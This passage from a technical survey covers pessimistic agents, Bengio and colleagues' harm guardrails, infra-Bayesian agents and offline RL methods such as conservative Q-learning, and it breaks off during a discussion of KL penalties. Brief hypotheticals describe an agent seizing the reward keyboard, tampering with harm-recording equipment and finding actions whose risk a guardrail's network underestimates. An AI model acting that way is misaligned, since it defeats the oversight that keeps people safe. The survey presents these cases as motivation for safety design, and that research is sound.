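The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to averaging, but its design favours averaging. The program draws the hidden list from the agent's prior, so the agent's average predictions are calibrated. A worst-case rule is most useful when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also mostly used values of $\alpha$ that are too large for the guarantee to apply. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 there is no guarantee at all.

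At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm far more often than the proposition requires. But it usually underestimated harm for arms whose true chance of harm was 0.5. The overestimates came from safer arms, so the overall rate made the guardrail look more reliable than it was on the more dangerous ones.

### When the prior is wrong

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prior is wrong in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making developed by Vanessa Kosoy and the writer Diffractor. It lets an agent treat several world models as possible without giving them probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. It still uses ordinary probabilities where it has reason to assign them.

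In the test, one of two arms gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points in "risky" worlds, but never in "safe" ones. A Bayesian agent has a prior on whether its world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and assumes the worse of the two kinds of world, but it uses the same probabilities as the Bayesian agent for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents in the table below always took the action they rated best. Regret is relative to the best policy for the actual world.

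| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |

Averaging over the plausible world models was as safe as planning for the worst when the prior was accurate, but it led to catastrophe in most runs when the prior was badly wrong. Posterior sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent. It fell short by 39.6 points, as much as it would lose by pulling the poorer arm 99 times.

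Pessimism may not protect Cohen and Hutter's agent from a wrong prior. At $\beta = 0.95$, an agent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on risky worlds leaves them out and pulls the dangerous arm. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by ignoring the weights, but its caution then depends entirely on which worlds its designers put on the list. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the agent knew only that one arm's chance of giving a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these chances could change at every step. It always chose the second arm, and would have continued to do so however often the first one gave a reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive, but if there is no adversary, the agent never benefits from what it observes.

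### Alarming theories that no evidence removes

Even a very high level of pessimism can require little extra evidence. At $\beta = 0.95$, the bird system that started with a weight of 0.9 on the harmless camera model needs two right answers before it can ignore the harmful model. At $\beta = 0.9999995$, it needs 20 in a row. The harmful model predicts many wrong answers, so ordinary evidence soon rules it out.

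The lasting drawback comes from false models that differ from the truth only about things nobody has tried. Suppose the new camera works perfectly at night, but one simple world model predicts that taking the first night picture will permanently break the system. A million daytime pictures would not change this model's weight relative to the true model. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem for their guardrail, since some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and no one knows a bound on how much they hamper the agent.

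Making the agent better at dismissing false models wouldn't solve this. The zero-reward model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is false, and the agent avoids unprecedented disasters only because it can't dismiss that model. One such model stops the robot from causing a first fire, and another stops it from opening a harmless door. To dismiss only the second, the agent would already need to know which events are harmful.

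A mentor can provide that knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues also suggest one for their guardrail. When the mentor takes a night picture and nothing breaks, that refutes the false model at once. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, the agent asks the mentor when the mentor might earn more reward, which also directs the mentor to new things that are useful to try. But this doesn't cover anything the mentor would never do. An agent pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply will probably not be the first to do any simple thing that its mentor avoids, even if that would be a great improvement. It can still outperform the mentor, as in the coin example, by choosing the better of the mentor's own actions more often.

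In the online post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen doubted that it would be useful at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it begins to act, and at a safe level it might never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that there is hope, because a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern that its data make at least 99% certain, and people very often overlook such patterns. This is plausible at 99% pessimism, but the theorem requires 99.99995% even for an event that takes only ten bits to describe.

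Cohen's other answer is that much lower levels may already prevent the worst behaviour. Suppose that operators type an agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent may have one world model in which its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and another in which it depends only on which keys somebody presses. Both models fit the past equally well. Seizing the keyboard is the best plan under the keyboard model but would earn very little under the satisfaction model. If the satisfaction model has 5% of the posterior and the keyboard model the rest, an agent at $\beta = 0.96$ includes both and does not seize the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for pessimism and say that reassuring arguments of this kind need more rigour.

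Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about tampering with a guardrail. The harm signal indicates whether harm has occurred in one theory, and whether the equipment has recorded harm in another. The two theories keep the same relative weight while the equipment works, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the plausible set. If tampering with the equipment counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

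### When the truth has no prior weight

All the theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior gives the true world some weight. Aryal and colleagues object that this is implausible for an agent in the open world. The world contains the agent itself, along with people and other systems at least as complex as the agent, so no set of models small enough to compute with will contain an exact description of it.

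Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can then go wrong. An agent has two theories of a coin that is in fact fair. Under one, the coin lands heads with some probability above a half, and under the other it lands tails with that same probability. Suppose the two theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. Each surplus head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5, and each surplus tail divides them by 1.5. With a surplus of 19 in either direction, the less favoured theory has a posterior weight below 0.0005, and after 1,000 flips a surplus of at least that size is more likely than not. The posterior never settles, but repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each false theory. If only one of the theories predicts harm from some action, a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0005$ will sometimes treat the action as dangerous and sometimes as safe, although the coin has not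 changed.

Cohen and Hutter address this by including every environment that a computer program could generate, which makes the assumption nearly harmless. But a prior spread over so many models gives little weight to any one of them, so $w$ is tiny and $\beta$ has to be even closer to 1. Bengio and colleagues hope instead for bounds that need only partial theories, such as a short account of how a particular action could go wrong. They compare this to the cautious stories people tell themselves before a risky decision. The infra-Bayesian approach also allows partial descriptions, like the intervals for the two arms. The tests by Aryal and colleagues don't show how well this approach works when the true world is missing from the possibilities the agent considers, because the tests always included it.

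### From theorems to working systems

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent with a large set of world models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm looks ahead until later rewards stop mattering, and evaluates every possible history up to that point. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before and the agent accepts an error of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. With only two actions and two possible results for each, there are about $10^{276}$ histories to evaluate, before considering the number of world models.

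The guardrail is easier because it judges one proposed action at a time. It still has to find the most alarming theory in the plausible set, which Bengio and colleagues say is much harder than estimating the posterior. They propose training neural networks for both tasks, so that most of the computation happens before the guardrail is used. Cohen's post suggests an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Either search may miss the theory that matters. The agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, and the guarantee would not cover those.

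Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, developed a way to estimate uncertainty with less computation. Gaussian processes are a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, but the computing time of the standard form grows with the cube of the amount of data. The computing time of Cohen's version grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, and the method did better than other fast versions on standard prediction tests. A pessimistic agent could use it as a component, but would need much more than this method.

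Ebtekar and Cohen have since designed a simpler agent, whose prior allows for a huge loss, so it does not have to search for a worst model. They criticise the 2020 agent for its more complicated rules, its lack of convergence rates and its looser safety bound, which depends on the complexity of the environment. They prove that the number of steps on which their agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. Their agent is still uncomputable, and its schedule for learning from mentors is slow. With the same 1% discount, the mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

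The guardrail idea has developed into a larger proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that keeps a Bayesian posterior over theories, favours simple theories that fit the data, and uses them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to train the predictor and use it as a guardrail. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset and gets no reward for the effects of its predictions. The guardrail blocks an action if the predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. If abstaining has a 0.1% chance of harm and acting has a 1% chance, the difference is about 2.3. Comparing the two risks helps in cases like the car on the motorway, where stopping is also dangerous.

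This guardrail now uses an approximation of the ordinary posterior probability, with safety margins for error, instead of looking for the most alarming plausible theory. Under stated assumptions, the 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It doesn't cover harm from mistakes due to too little data, or whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards at all, which are the errors the plausible set was meant to cover. In reply to the objection that exact inference is intractable, Bengio and colleagues say that approximation errors call for caution but don't give the predictor an incentive to cause harm.

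*CIVeX* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to language models that carry out computer tasks, such as restarting a service or changing a database index. The system estimates the benefit of a proposed action under several candidate diagrams of what causes what, and allows the action only if the low end of every estimate is at least zero. If the true diagram is among the candidates and some further assumptions hold, the chance that the system carries out a harmful action stays within a preset limit. Adding more candidates does not weaken this guarantee, because all of them must agree. But the chance is measured over all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. With a limit of 5%, if the system approves only one action in ten, half of the actions it approves could still be harmful.

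In practice, the value of this kind of planning depends heavily on the quality of the predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines language-model agents that use a world model's predictions to choose actions. Using the predictions to restrict actions made some agents safer in some environments, but the agents often completed fewer tasks and used much more computation. The predictions were unreliable about serious risks, especially those several steps ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers altered the predictions, so the gains must have come partly from something other than accurate prediction. A fall in accidents is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can detect unfamiliar dangers.

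## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Planning against the worst plausible world model takes far too much computation for most real tasks, and Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs a mentor. Less demanding forms of pessimism are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from records of past decisions, such as a hospital's patient files or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything new while it learns. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name two basic difficulties in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The records cover only some situations and actions, and the policy the agent should learn differs from the one that produced the records.

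### Why Q-learning overrates untried actions

Q-learning is a standard method that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and makes the best choices afterwards. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The method repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

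where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward in this target comes from the records. But the maximum covers every action possible in $s'$, including ones that nobody took there, and the estimates for those actions are little more than guesses.

Some estimates of an action's value are too high and others too low, and choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show this with a single choice among actions whose rewards include random noise with variance 1. Suppose there are ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the records contain 100 tries of each of nine actions and one try of the tenth. Because the tenth has so little data, it has the highest average about 44% of the time, and when it does, it appears to be worth about 0.9.

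When a task has many steps, the error spreads backwards. An inflated value for $s'$ raises the target for every state that leads to $s'$, which can then inflate the targets for earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in every update can build up to 10. An online learner would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't try it.

The effect is large in practice. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares methods on D4RL, a public collection of datasets mostly from simulated robots. Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For three walking or running robots, with data from a half-trained policy, a standard online method, soft actor-critic, scored −4.3, 0.8 and 0.9, while copying the recorded actions scored 36.1, 29.0 and 6.6.

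### Lower confidence bounds

One remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average probably exceeds. The penalty in the camera example was of this kind. For an action with $N$ recorded tries, the bound is

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

If the noise has a variance of 1, the average of $N$ tries typically misses the true value by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $c = 2$, the true value lies below the bound only about 2% of the time. Suppose the records show three actions:

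| Action | Tries | Average reward | Penalty with $c=2$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

A greedy learner goes by the averages and takes C. A pessimistic learner with $c = 2$ takes A. The choice depends on how pessimistic the learner is. It takes C if $c$ is below about 0.67, B if $c$ is between 0.67 and 1.33, and A if $c$ is higher.

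If every true value is within its penalty of the recorded average, the pessimistic learner loses at most twice the penalty of the best action, however badly the records cover the others. This is because the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, and that is at most two penalties below the best action's true value. The bound on the loss is 0.2 if A is really the best action, but it rises to 2 if C is.

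When situations rarely repeat, a density pseudo-count or the difference between networks' estimates can stand in for $N$. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks to estimate the same values, then subtract $\beta$ times half the difference between the two estimates from their average. They set $\beta$ to 1 in all their tests, which gives the lower of the two estimates. This adds almost no computation, but both networks can give the same wrong value.

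### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the lower confidence bound to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. Suppose a task has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and few enough states and actions to count. At step $h$, the algorithm estimates

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

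Here $\hat r_h$ is the average recorded reward, $\hat P_h$ is the share of records in which action $a$ led to each next state, $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the pessimistic value of that next state, and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty. The algorithm sets negative results to zero and caps the others at the maximum total reward possible over the remaining steps. It then picks the action with the highest estimate, uses that estimate as $\hat V_h(s)$, and moves back one step.

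*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, a 2021 paper, writes out the penalty for this case:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \frac{C H \log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded tries of $a$ in $s$ at step $h$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $C$ is a constant. If there are no tries, the formula uses $n = 1$. Unless $C$ is very small, that penalty cancels any reward the agent could still earn. The algorithm in effect assumes that an untried action is worth nothing.

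Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties bound the estimation errors, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the average total penalty along the paths the optimal policy might take. Suppose the delivery robot's best route has ten steps with a penalty of 0.02 each. The robot loses at most 0.4 points out of a possible 10, even if a thousand other corridors have one record or none. But if the best route goes through a door that doesn't appear in the records, the penalty at that door alone is large enough to make the bound useless.

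The records therefore need to cover only one good policy. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) calls this single-policy coverage, and calls the stronger requirement of covering every policy all-policy coverage. In the board game Go, almost any position can arise under some policy, so all-policy coverage would take an enormous amount of data. The logs of one competent player could provide single-policy coverage if they include enough games. Jin and colleagues show that with such coverage, the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

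They also prove that no other algorithm could do much better in the worst case. Some loss from gaps in the dataset is unavoidable, but an algorithm can avoid the loss that comes from choosing actions whose value it overestimates.

The optimality result assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of features that the designer already knows. Under weaker assumptions, data that covers one good policy may not be enough. If the designer knows only that the correct value function of one good policy is among the candidates, no algorithm can solve every such task with a realistic amount of data, according to results that Che collects. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying the linear guarantees to features from an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence. Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage first and not to deploy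 the policy if coverage is poor. The records must also come from the environment where the agent will act. For example, pessimism does not protect a robot that learned from last year's records of a building if the stairs have since been moved.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues built a method that needs neither counts nor explicit estimates of uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective, which takes about 20 lines of code. In its most common form, the network minimises

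$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

where all the averages are over the records.

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps each recorded action's value close to its target. The term with the logarithm is a soft maximum. For two actions with values of 1 and 3, it is about 3.13, just above the larger value. Minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions currently look best, whether or not the records contain them. The term with the minus sign raises the values of recorded actions, in proportion to how often they occur. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly these two terms count relative to the squared term.

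For a recorded action, the three forces balance at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of records in state $s$ with action $a$, and $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the share that the soft maximum assigns to that action, which is larger for actions with higher values. CQL lowers the value of an action that the learner would take more often than it appears in the records, and raises the value of one that the learner would take less often.

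Suppose the records took action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the learner's policy would take each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, B's value falls by 0.4 and A's rises by 0.044. The estimated value of the learner's policy falls by about 0.18 on average, while that of the policy that made the records is unchanged. If an action has no records, no data counteracts the reduction in its value, so the value would fall without limit if the method stored each action's value separately. In a network, the actions share parameters, so fitting the recorded actions limits how far the values of the others can fall.

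The main theorem concerns a simpler setting, in which the policy $\pi$ stays fixed, $\mu$ equals $\pi$, and the method can store every value exactly. In words, it states that

$$\text{estimated value} \le \text{true value} - \alpha \times \text{departure from the records} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The departure is the average of $\pi/\hat\pi_\beta - 1$ under the learner's policy, summed over future steps. In the example it is about 1.78 for a single step. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh this error, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

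The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each action's value, so A can end up overrated. Kumar and colleagues also consider a version without the upward push, which bounds every action's value from below but in the example lowers the policy's value by 0.28 instead of 0.18. They chose the version with the upward push because an agent that compares policies needs only the average.

The bound holds for a policy that changes during training only if it changes slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a learning rate about a tenth of that for the values. The proof also assumes that the records include every action at least occasionally in each recorded state, so it doesn't cover actions with no records, though the method pushes values down most for those actions.

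### Alpha as a prior about untried actions

Many statistical methods minimise a squared error plus a penalty. This often amounts to finding the most probable hypothesis under a prior that makes heavily penalised hypotheses unlikely. On this view, $\alpha$ sets the strength of a prior belief that actions rarely found in the records are worth less.

An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate. The imagined answers in Beta(9,1) count as ten observations whether the system has seen 20 pictures or 20,000. CQL averages the squared error over the records instead of summing it, so with a fixed $\alpha$ the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the data however many records there are. It behaves like a prior whose imagined observations increase in proportion to the real ones. For the penalty to act like an ordinary prior, $\alpha$ would have to be inversely proportional to the number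 of records.

Suppose that B appears to be worth 0.3 more than A, and the choice has no later consequences. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the recorded reward minus $\alpha$ times the departure from the records. The best policy under that objective takes B with a probability of

$$0.1 + \frac{0.3}{22.2\,\alpha},$$

up to a limit of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes B 11% of the time, barely more than the records do. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes B 24% of the time, and at 0.015 or below it always takes B. The number of records doesn't appear in this formula. If a million records confirmed that B was better by 0.3, a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ would still choose A three times out of four. A learner that used a lower confidence bound with $c = 2$ would switch to B entirely after a few hundred records.

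The designer can avoid this by lowering $\alpha$ as the dataset grows. The theorem allows this because less sampling error needs only a smaller penalty. Kumar and colleagues had the training procedure adjust $\alpha$ automatically in their robot experiments but fixed it in advance in their Atari experiments.

The prior in CQL is an assumption about whoever made the records. Penalizing B makes sense if they avoided it for a good reason, such as an injury they once saw, but is a mistake if they avoided it out of habit. More records of the same habit won't reveal the mistake.

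### The original results

In 2020, CQL's largest gains came from datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. With a mixture of expert and half-trained data for a two-legged walking robot, it scored 98.7, and the best of the other methods scored 11.3. With expert and random data for a hopping robot, the scores were 110.5 and 11.1. Several earlier methods first had to model the policy that produced the data, which is hard when the data came from several policies. On data from a single policy, CQL scored about the same as the best alternative.

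In the largest mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. With only 1% of the original Atari training data, it scored 14,012 points in *Q\*bert*, where the next best method scored 384. With 10% of the data, its advantage was less consistent, and other methods beat it in *Seaquest* and *Asterix*. Copying the recorded actions clearly worked better than CQL on only one of eight datasets for a robotic hand. On that dataset, for pen-turning, copying scored 56.9 and the better of two versions of CQL scored 40.3.

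Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL's estimated values with the rewards that its policies earned. In the three tasks they checked, CQL's estimates were below the true values, as intended, while the other methods tended to overestimate them.

### Too much pessimism

An $\alpha$ that suits one dataset can be wrong for another. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) shows that CQL's scores on walking tasks change sharply with $\alpha$, and cites several earlier groups who found the same.

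Designers can't easily choose $\alpha$ by testing candidates on the records either. Jiang and Xie explain that the most direct test gives more weight to recorded episodes that match what the new policy would have done. If the records come from random choices between two actions, a given policy matches a 20-step episode about once in a million. Methods that estimate values need far less data, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions the designer wanted to test. Trying each candidate in the real environment gives a clear answer, but avoiding such trials is the main advantage of learning offline.

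Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, relies less on estimates for untried actions. The ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then an estimate for the next state. CPQL's target uses recorded rewards from several steps of an episode and blends in estimates along the way, with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controlling the blend. Without the conservative penalty, the values settle at those of a mixed policy, which follows the recorded behaviour with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise.

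This also limits how much errors build up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 in every update can grow to 10 under the ordinary target, but only to about 5 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.1 with $\lambda = 0.9$. A smaller $\alpha$ is then enough to prevent overestimation. Kim and Oh prove that for a suitable $\alpha$, the mixed policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour.

Over 15 D4RL tasks with walking, running and hopping robots, CPQL scored 1,252.1 in total and CQL scored 1,010.2, or about 83 and 67 per task. In six maze tasks, the totals were 397.6 and 303.6, though CQL scored higher in one of the small mazes, 84.0 to 68.6. CPQL's scores on the walking tasks varied less with $\alpha$ than CQL's. Kim and Oh acknowledge that when the recorded behaviour is poor, following it for several steps can hurt performance, and the ordinary target may work better.

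Excess pessimism can also hurt performance after the offline stage. When Kim and Oh let agents continue learning online, the performance of those trained offline with CQL dropped at first, and the drop was larger for higher $\alpha$. Agents trained offline with CPQL either avoided the drop or recovered quickly.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the level of pessimism from state to state. It extends implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded actions and so never has to evaluate an untried one. IQL's setting $\tau$ determines how close a state's value comes to the best recorded results there. The value is an average at $\tau = 0.5$ and close to the best of those results at $\tau = 0.9$. UNIQ lowers $\tau$ where several value networks disagree and raises it where they agree.

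The amount of disagreement that counts as large differs between tasks, so UNIQ sets aside some records for calibration. It measures how badly the networks predict these records, finds a threshold $\hat q$ that most of the errors stay below, and computes

$$u(s) = \frac{\text{disagreement at } s}{\hat q}.$$

As $u$ rises past 1, $\tau$ falls from its high setting toward its low one. This use of held-out data comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives error bounds without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. However, $\hat q$ is one number for the whole dataset, and Upadhyay notes that it guarantees nothing about individual states.

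On nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, IQL 81.6 and CQL 78.3. EDAC, a method that penalises disagreement among many networks, averaged 92.9 but needed about ten times as much memory by Upadhyay's estimate. Kim and Oh also reported an average of 92.9 for CPQL on the same nine tasks, but they ran their tests separately from Upadhyay's.

Someone still has to set a penalty in UNIQ, which subtracts $\kappa$ times the disagreement from the value of the next state when it trains its Q-values. With $\kappa = 1$, it scored 77.4 on one walking task but only 13.7 on a hopping task. Upadhyay concludes that no single $\kappa$ suits every task, and chose it separately for each one. The evidence for this is thin. Without the penalty, UNIQ scored 82.5 and 58.1 on the same two tasks, and choosing $\kappa$ for each task raised the average over four tasks only from 57.7 to 59.4. These are single runs, and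 the complete version of UNIQ scored 59.3 on the hopping task here but 101.6 in the main comparison. Removing calibration had a larger effect on that task, reducing the score from 59.3 to 16.1.

### The Bayesian objection

All these methods produce a policy that stays fixed after deployment. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that this is a mistake, because the agent still sees the results of its actions. They apply the Bayes-adaptive approach, with the posterior from the records as the agent's starting belief. The best policy then generally depends on everything the agent has observed since deployment, and they prove that the best fixed policy can do far worse.

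They give the example of a driver whose records contain many trips on main roads and a few through a side street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main road takes 30 minutes, while the side street takes 20 if it is clear (probability 0.7) and 90 if it is blocked. A driver who commits to the side street takes 41 minutes on average, so the main road is the better of these two fixed plans. But if the driver can see the blockage, turn back and arrive in 36 minutes in total, trying the side street first takes only 24.8 minutes on average. A pessimistic penalty would rule this plan out because the side street has few records.

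Suppose a Bayesian agent's prior for each of the three actions in the table is equivalent to 11 imagined rewards of 0. Its estimates for A and B are then almost equal, at 0.487 and 0.486, and C is far behind at 0.24. The agent takes A if it will act only once, but tries B first if it will act many times and can keep learning. Trying B lowers the expected reward of the first choice by less than a thousandth of a point, while knowing B's true value would add about 0.066 points to every later choice. A lower confidence bound penalizes B for having few records, but for this agent the lack of records is a reason to try B. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, also contrasts treating an unseen action as bad with treating it as uncertain, as a Bayesian agent does.

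Computing the exact Bayesian policy is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a group of value networks. The networks start with equal weight. After each step, the agent checks how well each network's values fit the reward and the next state, and reduces the weight of those that fit badly. For example, if two networks have errors of 0.2 and 1.0, their weights become 72% and 28%. The policy receives the current weights as an input and trains on many different weights.

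They tested this in a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A picture tells the agent which one, but the agent sometimes misreads it. A fixed policy that picks a locked door keeps trying it until time runs out, while the adaptive policy moves on to another. The adaptive policy often succeeded even when only one network had read the picture correctly. The pessimistic policy did badly in such cases because a few mistaken networks were enough to penalise the right door.

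The gains elsewhere were smaller. The table compares the adaptive policy with a pessimistic fixed policy in new mazes and on D4RL:

| Test | Pessimistic policy | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| New mazes solved after training on 200 | 23% | 31% |
| New mazes solved after training on 1,000 | 75% | 79% |
| Walking robot, half-trained data | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Walking robot, mixed early data | 78.7 | 82.9 |
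| Hopping robot, mixed early data | 101.8 | 98.5 |

The difference with 1,000 mazes is no larger than the variation between runs. On D4RL datasets from random behaviour or with expert demonstrations, the two policies did equally well. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that there is little to adapt to in most D4RL datasets because they don't leave several clearly different possibilities open. The same would be true if the driver's records contained no side streets. Ghosh and colleagues also trained each value network in the D4RL tests with a pessimistic method, so those results don't show that an agent can do without pessimism during training.

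*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that tries to do without pessimism. The method stays close to the Bayesian formulation, training the policy on long simulated episodes from learned world models with no explicit penalty for uncertainty. According to the paper, an earlier method without a penalty, which used short simulated episodes, did worse on offline benchmarks than a similar method with one. That earlier method treated its learned model as the single true environment, so its poor results aren't evidence against considering many possible environments.

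Adaptation helps only if the agent can notice a mistake and recover from it. The driver can turn back from a blocked street, and the agent in the locked room can try another door. But a doctor who gives a patient a fatal dose cannot use what they learn to help that patient. The Bayesian policy must rely on its prior alone for a treatment that appears nowhere in the records. A fixed penalty on untried treatments would prevent the fatal dose without requiring an estimate of its probability, but it would also discourage an untried cure.

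## Limits set by closeness to an imitated human

Conservative Q-learning keeps an agent near the actions in its records. A language model almost never sees the same conversation twice, so developers who train one for reward need another way to keep it near familiar behaviour. They commonly start with a model that predicts what people write, train a copy of it for reward, and penalise the copy for moving away from the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that an agent without this penalty may exploit errors in the learned model that supplies its rewards. Developers hope that an agent kept close to an imitation of people won't do things that people would never do.

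### Measuring distance from the imitator

The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For policies $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

in units called nats. It averages, over the actions that $p$ takes, the logarithm of how much likelier $p$ is than $q$ to take them. As *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) sets out, the divergence is infinite if $p$ ever takes an action that $q$ never takes.

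Suppose a person who steers the delivery robot always takes the usual route instead of going through the new door. An imitator trained on the person's choices assigns a probability of 99% to the usual route and 1% to the door. An agent that expects a high reward behind the door always goes through it.

| Divergence | Value in nats | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| KL(person ‖ imitator) | 0.01 | Training the imitator makes this small |
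| KL(agent ‖ imitator) | 4.6 | The penalty limits this |
| KL(agent ‖ person) | infinite | Safety depends on this |

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the first two can be arbitrarily small while the third is infinite.

The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. Suppose the imitator is perfect and gives the door no probability. An agent that takes the door half the time then has an infinite divergence from the imitator, but the imitator's divergence from the agent is only 0.69. A penalty on the second divergence would mostly punish the agent for dropping the person's habits and do little to stop it from adding new ones.

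Developers use the first direction. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the imitator $q$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the best policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto q(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}.$$

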